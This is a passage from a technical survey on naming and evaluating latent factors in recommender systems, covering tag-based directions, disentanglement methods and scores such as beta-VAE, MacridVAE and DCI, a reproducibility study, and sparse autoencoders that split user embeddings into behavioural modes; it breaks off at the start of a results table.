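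On 164 common MovieLens tags, the ranking version put 80% of test pairs in the right order. It did better on "sci-fi" (91%) than on "funny" (78%). As a control, Göpfert and colleagues added an artificial tag for films released in odd years, which should be unrelated to taste. Accuracy on that tag was 51%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the method finds attributes related to preferences, and that an attribute without a good direction is of limited use for expressing preferences.

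The second conclusion is doubtful. Plenty of people care whether a film is a comedy, yet with the ordinary classifier, an artificial "comedy" tag copied from the films' listed genres scored 52.1%, about the same as the 51.9% for odd years. Comedies may be too varied for one direction to separate them from other films. The ranking version did somewhat better, at 62%.

People also use one word in several senses. Göpfert and colleagues therefore split users into groups, learned one direction per group, moved each user to the group whose direction fitted best, and repeated the process. To test this, they replaced the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with a single tag, "funny", choosing one of the three senses for each user. Splitting the users raised accuracy from 71% to 87%. But it also raised accuracy from 51% to 59% for the tag for odd years, which has only one sense, so some of the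 improvement probably came from the extra flexibility.

Göpfert and colleagues then tested their directions against an existing dataset in which 100 people who had not supplied the tags compared films they knew on attributes such as "violent". With clear differences counted double, the ranking method's directions agreed with about 60% of these comparisons, or 69% when each word could have several senses. The 69% is a favourable estimate, because the researchers gave each rater whichever sense best fitted that rater's own answers. Directions trained on other raters' comparisons reached 76% with a single sense. These results are good evidence that the directions correlate with people's judgements, and they show how much a direction depends on whose use of the word it was trained on.

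### Training factors that come with names

Many models have names or readable parts built in from the start. Non-negative factors are a mild form of this, since each can only add to a score. *What about Interpreting Features in Matrix Factorization-based Recommender Systems as Users?* also ties each factor to a representative user, so a person's vector describes a mixture of those users' tastes. On one standard dataset, this reduced accuracy slightly, and in some cases the loss was not significant. Someone still has to put each representative user's tastes into words.

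*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which each factor is an imaginary user, or type, with a rating from 1 to 5 for every film. Each real user is a weighted mix of these types, and the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If Ana is 70% a type that rates a film 5 and 30% a type that rates it 2, her predicted rating is 4.1. These numbers have a definite meaning before anyone names the types.

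A language model then named the five types, calling one "The Epic Enthusiast" and another "The Dark Explorer". Its prompt required the descriptions to differ, so their variety is not evidence that the types themselves differ. The test error was 0.85 with five types and 0.83 with three, a small increase in exchange for more detail. In the study, 326 people rated their recommendations and most also rated explanations, but they were not asked whether the types' names fitted.

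TagMF, by Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)*, makes each film's factors a weighted sum of its tag scores:

Q = A Θ

Row i of A records how strongly each tag applies to film i, from 0 to 1, and Θ contains the learned weights that link tags to factors. Loepp and colleagues take the main directions of ΘΘᵀ, much as SVD does for a table of ratings, so that the axes don't depend on an arbitrary rotation. One factor has weights of 0.50 for "fantasy", −0.39 for "action" and −0.48 for "violence", and its top films include *The Wizard of Oz*. Another has weights of 0.44 for both "fantasy" and "action", and its top films include *Star Wars*.

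The constraint means that two films with identical tag scores get identical vectors, even if audiences react to them differently. With at least 50 tags, TagMF still had a slightly lower error than ordinary factorization, but the experiments used only 1% or 10% of the users. With so little data, the ordinary model tends to overfit, which the tags help to prevent. In a study with 46 participants, people rated the recommendations 3.65 out of 5 when they had started by choosing tags, compared with 3.16 for ordinary factorization. The participants were rating the films, not the factors' meanings, which Loepp and colleagues assessed themselves.

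*MMF* (Su, Erfani and Zhang, 2019) gives a vector to each director, actor, genre and plot topic. The dot product of a user's vector and the vector for "thriller" is that user's rating of thrillers. To predict a user's rating of a film, the model multiplies the user's rating of each of the film's attributes by two learned weights, one for the user and one for the film, and averages the results. The vectors' coordinates remain nameless, but nobody needs to interpret them. Like ordinary factors, however, the attribute ratings have no fixed scale. Reversing the signs of the thriller vector and of every user's weight for "thriller" would even turn a liking for thrillers into a dislike without changing any prediction. Only the product of the weights and the rating should therefore be interpreted.

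Other models take their names from written reviews. A typical objective fits two tables at once:

‖R − PQᵀ‖² + α ‖Y − QVᵀ‖²

Here R is the table of ratings, and Y records what reviewers wrote about each item. Both tables share the item factors Q, and V links each factor to words. In explicit factor models, Y contains opinions on named features, such as a phone's battery. In review-topic models, each factor corresponds to a topic, a group of words that tend to occur together. The constant α sets the weight given to the text, which supplies the factors' names. If α is small, the text hardly constrains the factors, and if it is large, the factors may describe how people write reviews better than what they like.

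According to Su and colleagues, the explicit factor model performs poorly for items with few reviews. In *Xpl-CF*, Almutairi, Sidiropoulos and Yang (2021) add that text unrelated to the ratings lowers accuracy and produces wrong explanations. They also mention tests of explained recommendations on live shopping sites, but these tests can't confirm that a factor is named correctly, because customers can respond well to an explanation even if the name is wrong.

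Almutairi and colleagues' own model is a form of prototype-based factorization, which uses known examples instead of text. A penalty pushes each user's vector towards a weighted sum of a few films' vectors, with no negative weights, and each film's vector towards a similar sum of users' vectors. The films with the largest weights serve as the description of the user. For a user who mostly liked comedies and romances, the list included *The Fog*, a horror film, and *Free Willy 3*. Removing the highest-weighted ratings and retraining worsened predictions more than removing random ones, so the lists contain information about the user. Almutairi and colleagues did not ask people whether the lists made sense.

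These models often predict slightly better than ordinary factorization. The figures are root mean squared errors, so lower is better, and they should be compared only within a row.

| Model and data | Ordinary factorization | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| MMF, MovieLens 100k | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| MMF, about 1,000 Netflix films | 1.061 | 0.919 |
| Xpl-CF, MovieLens 100K, 10 factors | 0.923 | 0.912 |
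| Xpl-CF, MovieLens 100K, 100 factors | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Xpl-CF, investors' shareholdings, 10 factors | 1.203 | 1.248 |
| Xpl-CF, investors' shareholdings, 50 factors | 1.210 | 1.192 |

MMF receives attributes that ordinary factorization does not, so its gains don't show that a model can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. On the larger Netflix sample, a better version of factorization reached 0.986, which cuts MMF's advantage by about half.

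### Names that fit for the wrong reason

Suppose a factor tracks only popularity. In a catalogue of 1,000 films, the 100 popular ones have a value of 1.0 on it and the others have −0.5. Sixty of the popular films and 90 of the others are action films.

| | Popular films | Other films | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 60 films at 1.0 | 90 films at −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Not action | 40 films at 1.0 | 810 films at −0.5 | −0.43 |

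"Action" is the wrong name for this factor. Most of the films at the top are action films, and action films have a higher average score on it, but genre makes no difference among films with similar numbers of ratings.

Common ways of choosing sample films make this mistake more likely. Kunkel and colleagues gave popularity the largest weight, and Loepp and colleagues showed only films with at least 10,000 ratings. Both choices are reasonable because people need to have heard of the films, but they may help explain why "action" came up for so many factors. Srisoparp and Ponnoprat faced a similar problem in *Discovering Topics from Linear Autoencoders* (2026), where they extracted topics (groups of films or other items) from a recommender without using any text. A popular item occurs with so many others that it can appear near the top of many topics. They reduce this effect by dividing each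 item's column of data by its popularity raised to an adjustable power.

A name can also fit the films at the top of a factor's list but not most of those below them. For example, the ten highest films might all be horror films with a value of 3, while the next thousand have a value of 1.5. If only 10% of those thousand are horror films, the same share as in the whole catalogue, the name "horror" doesn't distinguish them from other films. Yet as a group they matter much more to the model, because their squared values add up to 2,250, compared with 90 for the top ten. The name therefore covers less than 4% of the total for all 1,010 films.

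Automatic labelling often relies on extreme examples. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) gives a language model the ten users on whom a feature is most active and ten random users on whom it is inactive. A label can separate these two groups perfectly and still be wrong about users on whom the feature is moderately active. The remedy is to sample users from every activation level and check how often the label applies at each.

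Gender is harder, because a name can reflect a real correlation and still be inaccurate. Women and men differ on average in what they watch, so a probe may be able to predict gender from user vectors even though nobody supplied it. If the probe is right for 80% of users, naming its direction "female" would misdescribe one user in five, including men who like films that mostly women watch. Koren and colleagues explain that a user's value on a factor measures how much that user likes films with high values on it, so "likes films popular with women" is a more accurate name than "is a woman".

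Labelling shoppers involves the same step from behaviour to identity. In its instructions for one dataset, *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* tells the language model that the vectors encode only which categories people bought and roughly how often, then asks it to infer who these people are, including their stage of life and household. A label such as "new parents" may be a good guess, but it goes beyond what the vector contains.

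The direction may still be harmful. If moving users along it changes which jobs or loans they see, leaving gender out of the data has not made the recommendations independent of gender. A probe cannot show whether this happens. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports both a gender-sensitive direction in embeddings learned from behaviour and a causal test of it. Such a test measures the effect of the direction inside the model, not the effect of a person's gender.

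### Checking names with people

Researchers who study topic models had also been naming topics by looking at their most probable words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised a test that doesn't require anyone to suggest a name. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Paid online workers saw the six words in random order and tried to pick out the intruder. Most people should find it if the topic is coherent, but if the words have nothing in common, they can only guess and will be right about one time in six.

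The intruder has to be probable in some other topic, because otherwise people might notice it just for being an unusual word. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model and found that models better at predicting unseen text could have less meaningful topics. So choosing a model for its accuracy doesn't guarantee topics that people can name, and the same may well be true of recommenders.

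The equivalent for a latent factor is to show five films with high values on it and one film with a low value on it but a high value on another factor. All six should be about equally well known. Testing films further down the list as well would show whether the factor is coherent only at the top.

An intruder test still cannot confirm a particular name. If the proposed name is "horror", people may find the odd film out because it is forty years older than the others. To test the name, one could show people two films that nobody used in choosing it, ask which contains more horror, and check whether that film has the higher value on the factor. If the pairs come from the whole catalogue and the two films in each have similar numbers of ratings, the popularity factor above, under the name "action", would agree with people's answers about 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

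## Disentangled factors and how they are measured

The popularity factor named "action" tracks a single property but has the wrong name. Another common fault is that a factor fits its name but also tracks other properties. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent factor carries information about only one underlying property of the data. If a film had more horror but was otherwise unchanged, one factor should change and the others should stay the same. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe this as the key intuition and add that no formal definition is widely accepted.

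People easily confuse disentanglement with three other qualities, each of which an entangled factor can also have.

| Quality | What it requires | How an entangled factor can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | The factor is zero for most films | It is active on only 2% of films, half of them horror films and half musicals |
| Independence | One factor's value doesn't help to predict another's | Independent bell-curve factors for horror and age, with equal variance, stay independent after a 45-degree rotation, but each is now a blend |
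| A name | People agree on a word for the factor | "Horror" fits, but the factor also rises with the film's age |

Disentangled factors can be correlated or hard to interpret. Horror and thrillers could each have their own factor, yet the two factors would rise together in users who like both genres. A factor might also track a single property that nobody has a word for. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) lists interpretability as a separate requirement because informative and independent factors may still mean nothing to people.

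Disentanglement also depends on which properties are on the list. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit with a temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Physical laws connect the four, so only two can vary freely. A model could reasonably have factors for just temperature and current, or for all four. The right choice depends on what the model is for, and nobody can work it out from the factors alone.

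### The β-VAE penalty

Most attempts to disentangle factors automatically start from the variational autoencoder. As in Mult-VAE, an encoder turns a user's row of clicks x into a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent number. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty on these numbers by a constant β greater than 1. Training maximizes

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

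The first term is higher when the clicks are reconstructed more accurately from the latent numbers z. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard bell curve p. For one factor it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A factor with those values for every user adds no penalty and carries no information. Recording that Ana loves horror, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, gives a KL of 3.8, or a penalty of about 15 if β is 4. This is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than the penalty.

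Averaged over all users, the penalty is the sum of two parts. The first is how much information the factors carry about the clicks, and the second is the distance between the factors' overall distribution and the standard bell curve, in which all factors are independent. A larger β therefore removes information and pushes the factors towards independence, but neither part involves horror or any other property.

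The penalties do not even make the factors fully independent. Locatello and colleagues tested β-VAE and five related methods on images and found that the penalties made randomly drawn values of z less correlated. But researchers normally use the means as the embedding, and for all but one method the means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Recommenders also tend to need a low β rather than a high one. *Learning Disentangled Representations for Recommendation* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that Mult-VAE with an adjustable β predicts well only when β is far below 1.

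### MacridVAE

Ma and colleagues designed MacridVAE to get around this by separating a person's interests at two levels. The upper level distinguishes broad concepts, such as bags and phones, and the lower level is meant to separate details within a concept, such as a bag's size and colour. The model receives no category labels and works in four steps.

1. It assigns items to concepts. Each of K concepts has a learned vector called a prototype. The model takes the cosine between an item's vector and every prototype, divides by 0.1, and converts the results to probabilities. If a handbag has a cosine of 0.8 with one prototype and 0.5 with another, and there are only these two, it belongs to the first with a probability of about 95%.
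2. It builds one vector per concept for each user. To get Ana's "bags" vector, a neural network processes only the items in her history that belong to that concept. With seven concepts and ten numbers per vector, Ana has 70 numbers in total.
3. It scores each item using only the user's vector for that item's concept. Ana's taste in phones therefore can't raise one handbag above another.
4. It applies the β-VAE penalty to the numbers in every vector, with β much larger than 1.

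The cosine matters in the first step. When Ma and colleagues used a dot product instead, most items ended up in a single concept, because a prototype with a very long vector can have the largest dot product with almost every item.

Ma and colleagues tested the upper level on items from seven categories on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. They set K to seven, and a plot of the learned concepts looked much like a plot of the real categories. This comparison is only visual. A service that doesn't know how many categories it has would also have to guess K. For the lower level, they changed one number at a time and looked at which items came up. One number seemed to control bag size and another bag colour. Changing a third moved the results from chicken to beef to mutton to seafood, which is harder to describe as one property. These were selected examples, and they acknowledge that not all the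 numbers were understandable.

Their only numerical measure of the lower level is 1 minus the average absolute correlation between pairs of factors. It measures independence, so the two blended factors in the table above would get a perfect score.

MacridVAE predicted well. On the Taobao data it scored 0.291 on NDCG@100, a measure that gives more credit for correct items near the top of the list, against 0.239 for the best alternative. On MovieLens-20M the scores were closer, at 0.425 and 0.419. Ma and colleagues suggest that disentanglement contributed to the gains. But giving each user several vectors could help even without disentanglement, since a single vector has to average a person's taste in bags with their taste in phones.

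### Why data alone cannot disentangle

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can reliably disentangle factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the distribution of the factors unchanged.

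The proof builds such a transformation. Suppose films vary in horror and age, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one film has the values (0.9, 0.5).

1. Replace each value with the number at the same percentile of a bell curve. This gives (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees. This gives (0.91, 0.91), and the cloud of all films looks the same as before because it is round.
3. Convert back to percentiles. This gives (0.82, 0.82).

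If the film's horror drops to 0.5 and its age doesn't change, the new values drop to (0.5, 0.5). Both new factors change when only horror changes, so they are entangled. Yet across all films they are evenly spread and independent, just like the originals. A decoder that first reverses the three steps produces the same data from them, so more data can't show which pair is right.

This goes further than the rotation problem in matrix factorization. Rohe and Zeng could recover the axes of heavy-tailed factors because their model is linear. A neural network can transform the factors to follow a normal distribution, rotate them and then reverse the transformation, so a non-normal distribution is no longer enough to identify the axes.

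The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since a model's built-in biases may happen to suit the data. For example, an ordinary VAE's encoder gives each latent variable a separate spread but can't represent correlated errors, so some rotations fit worse than others. But the axes that fit best aren't necessarily the ones people would choose.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets, and measured their disentanglement with six scores. Method accounted for only 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so two models trained with the same method and penalty strength could score very differently.

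They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that did best on one labelled dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59% of the time on a different dataset, where chance would give about 50%. The images were mostly synthetic, with few and independent underlying properties, so separating those properties should be easier than separating people's tastes. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score and not by another.

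One solution is to use labels. *Disentangling Preference Representations for Recommendation Critiquing with β-VAE* (Nema, Karatzoglou and Radlinski, 2021) ties some of the factors to known attributes so that users can adjust their recommendations.

Another approach is to assume something about which observations each factor affects. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) start from a model that has already found the right factors up to a rotation. They prove that the factors can be recovered, up to order and sign, if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't cancel out. Their method picks the rotation with the fewest connections between factors and observations. In a film recommender, any two tastes would need at least one film whose appeal depends on one of them and not at all on the other. That may be roughly true of people, but a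 factor learned by ordinary matrix factorization usually has at least a small value for every film.

### Scoring disentanglement

The scores that recommender researchers use come from work by Eastwood and Williams in 2018. They require a list of K true properties. For each property j, a classifier learns to predict it from the M latent factors, and Fᵢⱼ records how much the classifier relies on factor i. The disentanglement of factor i is

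Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ

with logarithms to base K. The completeness of property j reverses the roles:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ

with logarithms to base M. The overall scores D and C are averages of these, weighted by total importance, and run from 0 to 1. D is high if each factor serves one property, and C is high if each property needs only one factor.

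Suppose there are two properties, horror and age, and 90% of a factor's importance is for horror and 10% for age. Then 0.9 log 0.9 is −0.137 and 0.1 log 0.1 is −0.332, so the factor scores 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53. That is low for a factor that is mostly about horror. On a list of 20 properties, the same split would score 0.89, because the base of the logarithm is the number of properties. Scores from lists of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

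With three factors and two properties, the two scores can come apart completely.

| Where the importance lies | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 for horror, factor 2 for age | 1 | 1 |
| Factors 1 and 2 equally for horror, factor 3 for age | 1 | 0.68 |
| Factor 1 for both properties | 0 | 1 |
| All three factors equally for both properties | 0 | 0 |

A representation can have a low score and still contain the information. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a linear mixture of the true properties can have a D of 0 even though a linear probe recovers every property perfectly. The original framework therefore has a third score, informativeness, which measures how accurately the classifiers predict.

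The number of factors also limits D. If the importances for each property add up to 1, D can't exceed log M / log K, where M is the number of factors and K is the number of properties. With ten factors and 20 properties, each factor has to represent two properties on average, so the highest possible score is 0.77. With two factors, it is 0.23.

Joshi and colleagues looked for further faults by constructing factors whose relation to the true properties they knew. D fell when the true properties were correlated, even if the factors were perfectly disentangled. D was also too high for entangled models with many spare factors. An entangled model's score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of factors grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of properties. Joshi and colleagues recommend always scoring a set of random factors for comparison.

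### A reproducibility study

In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) applied D and C to five recommenders: plain SVD, a denoising autoencoder (MultiDAE), Mult-VAE, β-VAE and MacridVAE. They used a list of the most popular items as a baseline for accuracy. The four datasets were MovieLens 1M, Amazon CDs, Yelp businesses and Goodreads children's books, with between about 6,000 and 117,000 users each. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

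No recommender dataset comes with a list of true properties, so the researchers built one. For three of the datasets, they grouped the 100 most common tags or categories into 20 clusters. For Goodreads, they merged readers' bookshelves by hand. A user counts as having a property if at least half the items in their history belong to that cluster or shelf.

These properties are a rough stand-in for the causes of people's choices. The clusters can overlap, so the properties are probably correlated, which lowers D. The study also counted every rating as a positive signal, so a user who gave horror films one star can still be recorded as having the horror property. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) proposes an index that needs no list of properties, but describes the index as a proxy that doesn't establish what causes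 the data.

Dervishaj and colleagues' first finding was that they could not reproduce published disentanglement scores. Nema and colleagues had reported a D of 0.745 for β-VAE on MovieLens, while Dervishaj and colleagues list their own result as 0.188. The 0.188 is probably a copying error, because it is identical to their β-VAE score on Yelp and their full results give 0.131 for MovieLens. On Goodreads, they got 0.105, compared with the published 0.484.

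Dervishaj and colleagues tried other classifiers without success and asked for the original code but did not receive it. The limit on D may explain part of the gap. The earlier work used a fixed number of factors, while the new study tuned the number between 2 and 20, and a model with few factors can't score well on 20 properties.

The second finding was that the models designed for disentanglement were not the most disentangled. Recall here is measured on the top ten recommendations.

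| Dataset | D: SVD | D: MacridVAE | C: SVD | C: MacridVAE | Recall: SVD | Recall: MacridVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | 0.264 | 0.202 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.359 | 0.208 | 0.367 | 0.381 |
| Yelp | 0.299 | 0.221 | 0.269 | 0.237 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Goodreads | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.279 | 0.253 | 0.250 | 0.408 |

SVD had the highest completeness of the five models on every dataset, although β-VAE came within 0.002 of it on Amazon. MacridVAE had the highest disentanglement only on Goodreads. The β-VAE result is more damaging to the theory behind its penalty, because β-VAE had lower disentanglement and less accurate recommendations than Mult-VAE on all four datasets.

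The classifiers may have predicted many properties from the same few strong factors, which would explain SVD's high completeness and low disentanglement on MovieLens. The study doesn't report which factors the classifiers used.

Accuracy had no consistent link with disentanglement. A correlation that compares results only within groups was significant when the researchers grouped the results by model, but not when they grouped them by dataset. They conclude that the data don't support the supposed trade-off between disentanglement and accuracy. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they tuned every model for accuracy. A direct test would raise β step by step in one model and measure accuracy and disentanglement at each step.

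### Is the link with interpretability built in?

The study's third and most encouraging finding is that disentanglement correlated with interpretability, at between 0.51 and 0.95 across all models and datasets. Dervishaj and colleagues take this as support for the common claim that disentangled factors are easier to interpret. But the study didn't test whether people could interpret the factors, and its interpretability measures reuse the classifiers used to compute D and C.

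The two measures, LIME-global and SHAP-global, use LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. The researchers applied each method to each property's classifier and averaged the absolute contributions over all users. This gave each property a profile of how much its classifier relies on each latent factor. They compared every pair of profiles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no factor in common. The interpretability score is the average divergence over all pairs.

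D turns out to be almost the same calculation. If each property's importances add up to 1, its formula can be rearranged into

D = (entropy of the average profile − average entropy of the profiles) / log K

The top line is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of all K profiles. With two properties and the profiles (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), D and the interpretability score are both 0.53. With more properties, they can differ. For example, if two properties depend only on one factor and two others depend only on a second factor, D is 0.5 and the interpretability score, which is an average over pairs, is 0.67. Both measures are still 0 when all the profiles are identical and 1 when none overlap.

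The remaining difference is how the profiles are made. D uses the importances that the decision trees calculate during training, while the other measures use LIME or SHAP. Eastwood and colleagues had suggested calculating D from average absolute contributions, which would give it the same input as SHAP-global. We would therefore expect a strong correlation whether or not the factors make sense to people. Its size mostly reflects how well two ways of measuring importance agree.

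D and LIME-global scores don't agree perfectly. On MovieLens, MacridVAE has a lower D than SVD but a higher LIME-global score (0.337 against 0.304). Dervishaj and colleagues describe MacridVAE as the most interpretable model, but it leads in only five of the eight comparisons. On Yelp, it has the lowest LIME-global score of the five models.

No replication seems to have appeared. In *Disentanglement and Interpretability in Recommender Systems*, a March 2026 episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, Dervishaj again described the correlation as strong. Göpfert and colleagues used an artificial tag for odd release years, and a similar control would be simple here. One could group the 100 tags at random instead of by similarity, train new classifiers on these meaningless properties and recalculate both measures. If the correlation stayed as high, it would not be evidence about interpretability.

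## Splitting recommender embeddings with sparse autoencoders

A model with 20 numbers per film probably distinguishes more than 20 kinds of film, so it can't give each kind its own latent factor. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might give each kind its own feature, because it can have more features than the embedding has numbers.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose user vectors have only two numbers but people have three separate tastes.

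| Taste | Direction |
|---|---|
| Horror | (1, 0) |
| Musicals | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Westerns | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The first number is high for horror fans and low for fans of either musicals or westerns, and no rotation can give three tastes an axis each when there are only two axes. An SAE with three features can still separate them. A user at (0.25, 0.435) is half horror and half musicals, with weights of 0.5 each. Weights of 0.7 for horror, 0.7 for musicals and 0.2 for westerns give the same point, because the three directions add up to zero. But those weights total 1.6 instead of 1, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the first description.

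Researchers use the term "superposition" for this way of representing more concepts than there are dimensions. It works only if most people have few tastes. Someone with all three tastes in equal amounts would be at (0, 0), the same point as someone with none.

SAEs also avoid the rotation problem, because rotating the embeddings and the dictionary in the same way leaves the activations, squared error and penalty unchanged. But stretching the embeddings changes the error. Some studies rescale each coordinate to equal variance before training, which makes the features depend on the original axes again.

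*From Insight to Intervention* (2026) argues that a large dictionary and strict sparsity push each feature to specialize in one concept. But the sparsity penalty only measures how active the features are. If many people like both horror and musicals, one feature for the combination can incur a lower penalty than two separate ones, so researchers need to test whether each feature has specialized.

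### Why a user vector might be a mixture

In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of structure. They assume that behaviour comes from a set of modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent", and that mode k produces the purchase z with probability pₖ(z). Each user has a weight wₖ for every mode. The weights are never negative, add up to one and are mostly zero. Each purchase comes from one mode, chosen according to these weights, so the user's purchases follow the distribution

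p(z) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(z)

Now let the user's embedding u be the average of the vectors f(z) of everything they bought. Its expected value is

E[u] = Σ_z p(z) f(z) = Σₖ wₖ Σ_z pₖ(z) f(z) = Σₖ wₖ dₖ

Here dₖ is the centre of mode k, the average vector of the products bought in that mode. If the centre for dog lovers is (1, 0) and the centre for coffee drinkers is (0.6, 0.8), a user who is 70% dog lover and 30% coffee drinker has an expected embedding of (0.88, 0.24). An SAE trained on many such users should learn the centres as its dictionary and each user's mode weights as its activations.

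The equation holds only on average. Someone with ten purchases might make five of them as a dog lover instead of seven, which would move their vector. It still holds after any fixed linear transformation, which extends it to some matrix factorizations. If training gives every cell of a click table equal weight, the best user vector for given item vectors is

pᵤ = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹ Σ qᵢ

where the rows of Q are the item vectors and the sum runs over the items the user clicked. This is a fixed matrix times a sum of item vectors, so the user is again a weighted sum of centres, multiplied by the number of clicks. With the confidence weights of Hu and colleagues, the matrix differs from user to user and the argument is only approximate.

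The argument is weaker still for transformers, because an item's vector depends on the rest of the history. Kozaczuk and colleagues argue that the average over all positions should still be roughly a sum of centres, provided the network's internal features respond in proportion to the modes. SASRec normally uses only the last position, and they offer a conjecture for that case.

The derivation also doesn't determine what counts as one mode. We could split "dog lover" into owners of large dogs and owners of small dogs, and the equation would still be true. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the centres from the embeddings.

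### A test with 75 known modes

To test whether this is possible, Kozaczuk and colleagues created 100,000 artificial shoppers. The language model Claude generated 75 modes, such as "birdwatcher" and "mechanical keyboard builder". Each shopper had two to six of these modes, with random weights. Claude then wrote each shopper a matching purchase history, typically of about 55 products, with 5% to 20% of purchases unrelated to the shopper's modes. The researchers used a text model to turn the product names into vectors, averaged the vectors for each shopper, and compressed each average to between 16 and 128 numbers by random projection.

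They compared an SAE with 300 features against several alternatives.

| Method | How it describes a user |
|---|---|
| PCA | Values along perpendicular directions of greatest variation |
| ICA | Values along directions chosen to be as independent as possible |
| K-means | Similarity to the centres of clusters of users |
| NMF | A non-negative sum, after shifting all the numbers above zero |
| Partly frozen SAE | An SAE whose dictionary stays close to its random starting directions |
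| Random directions | Positive values along 300 random directions |

Every method except NMF had about as many active components per user as there were true modes. A mode counted as recovered if a direction in the method's dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the mode's true centre. The researchers also measured alignment, the cosine between a user's recovered weights and the true ones.

The recovery threshold is easier to meet by chance in small embeddings. 300 random directions would match about 23% of the modes in 16 dimensions, but almost none in 128. This may be why the partly frozen SAE did about as well as the ordinary one only in the smallest embeddings.

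The SAE recovered most modes at every size. PCA never recovered more than 9%, because the centres are not perpendicular, and NMF always recovered fewer than the SAE. K-means did much better:

- It recovered about 80% of the modes at every size, which tied with the SAE at 16 numbers.
- Its alignment matched or slightly exceeded the SAE's with up to 24 numbers.
- With 512 clusters instead of 75, it recovered more modes than the SAE with up to 48 numbers, but its alignment did not catch up.

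ICA had better alignment than the SAE at 48 numbers and above, but it recovered fewer modes. The data suited ICA because the modes were assigned almost independently, while real tastes are probably more correlated.

This first test built the averaging assumption into the data. For a harder test, Kozaczuk and colleagues trained SASRec on the same purchases, using product identities instead of text, and averaged its final vectors for each user.

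| Method | Alignment | Median correlation with best-matching mode | Modes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear readout | 0.78 | – | – |
| SAE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| SAE, similar features merged | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| ICA | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| K-means | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

The SAE recovered nearly every mode, but its typical feature had a correlation of only 0.28 with the mode it matched best. The cause is feature splitting, in which several features share one mode. Suppose that the centres for dogs and coffee are perpendicular and have length 1. A user with half of each needs two activations of 0.5, which add up to 1. A single feature pointing halfway between the centres describes the same user with an activation of 0.71, and so incurs a smaller penalty in training, which penalizes total activation. With 300 features for 75 modes, the SAE can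 learn separate features for dog lovers who drink coffee and dog lovers who garden, in which case no single feature tracks dog lovers.

Merging features whose directions had a cosine above 0.45 undid much of the splitting. On the 128-dimensional averaged product vectors, it raised the median correlation from about 0.35 to 0.70. But many of the merged features' top users still did not belong to the matching mode. For each mode, the researchers took the feature that best ranked its members and selected as many top users as the mode had members. On average, 53% of those users had the mode, compared with 39% for K-means, 28% for raw coordinates and 75% for ICA.

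A plausible label would have revealed little of this. Someone could reasonably label a feature for dog lovers who drink coffee "dog lovers", because the users who rank highest on it all love dogs, even though it misses most dog lovers. Labels also can't show which modes have no feature, or whether a user who is 70% dog lover comes out as 70% or 30%. Checking either requires knowing the right answers in advance.

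### Purchases and film ratings

With real users, nobody knows the modes, so Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether the features helped to find people who fit a description. They had a language model pick the features whose labels were relevant to a request such as "new parent", then ranked users by how active those features were for them. Lift is the number of matching users at the top of the list divided by the number expected in a random selection of the same size. The text comparison ranks users by how similar the request is to the names of what they bought or watched.

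| Data | SAE | K-means | ICA | Text comparison |
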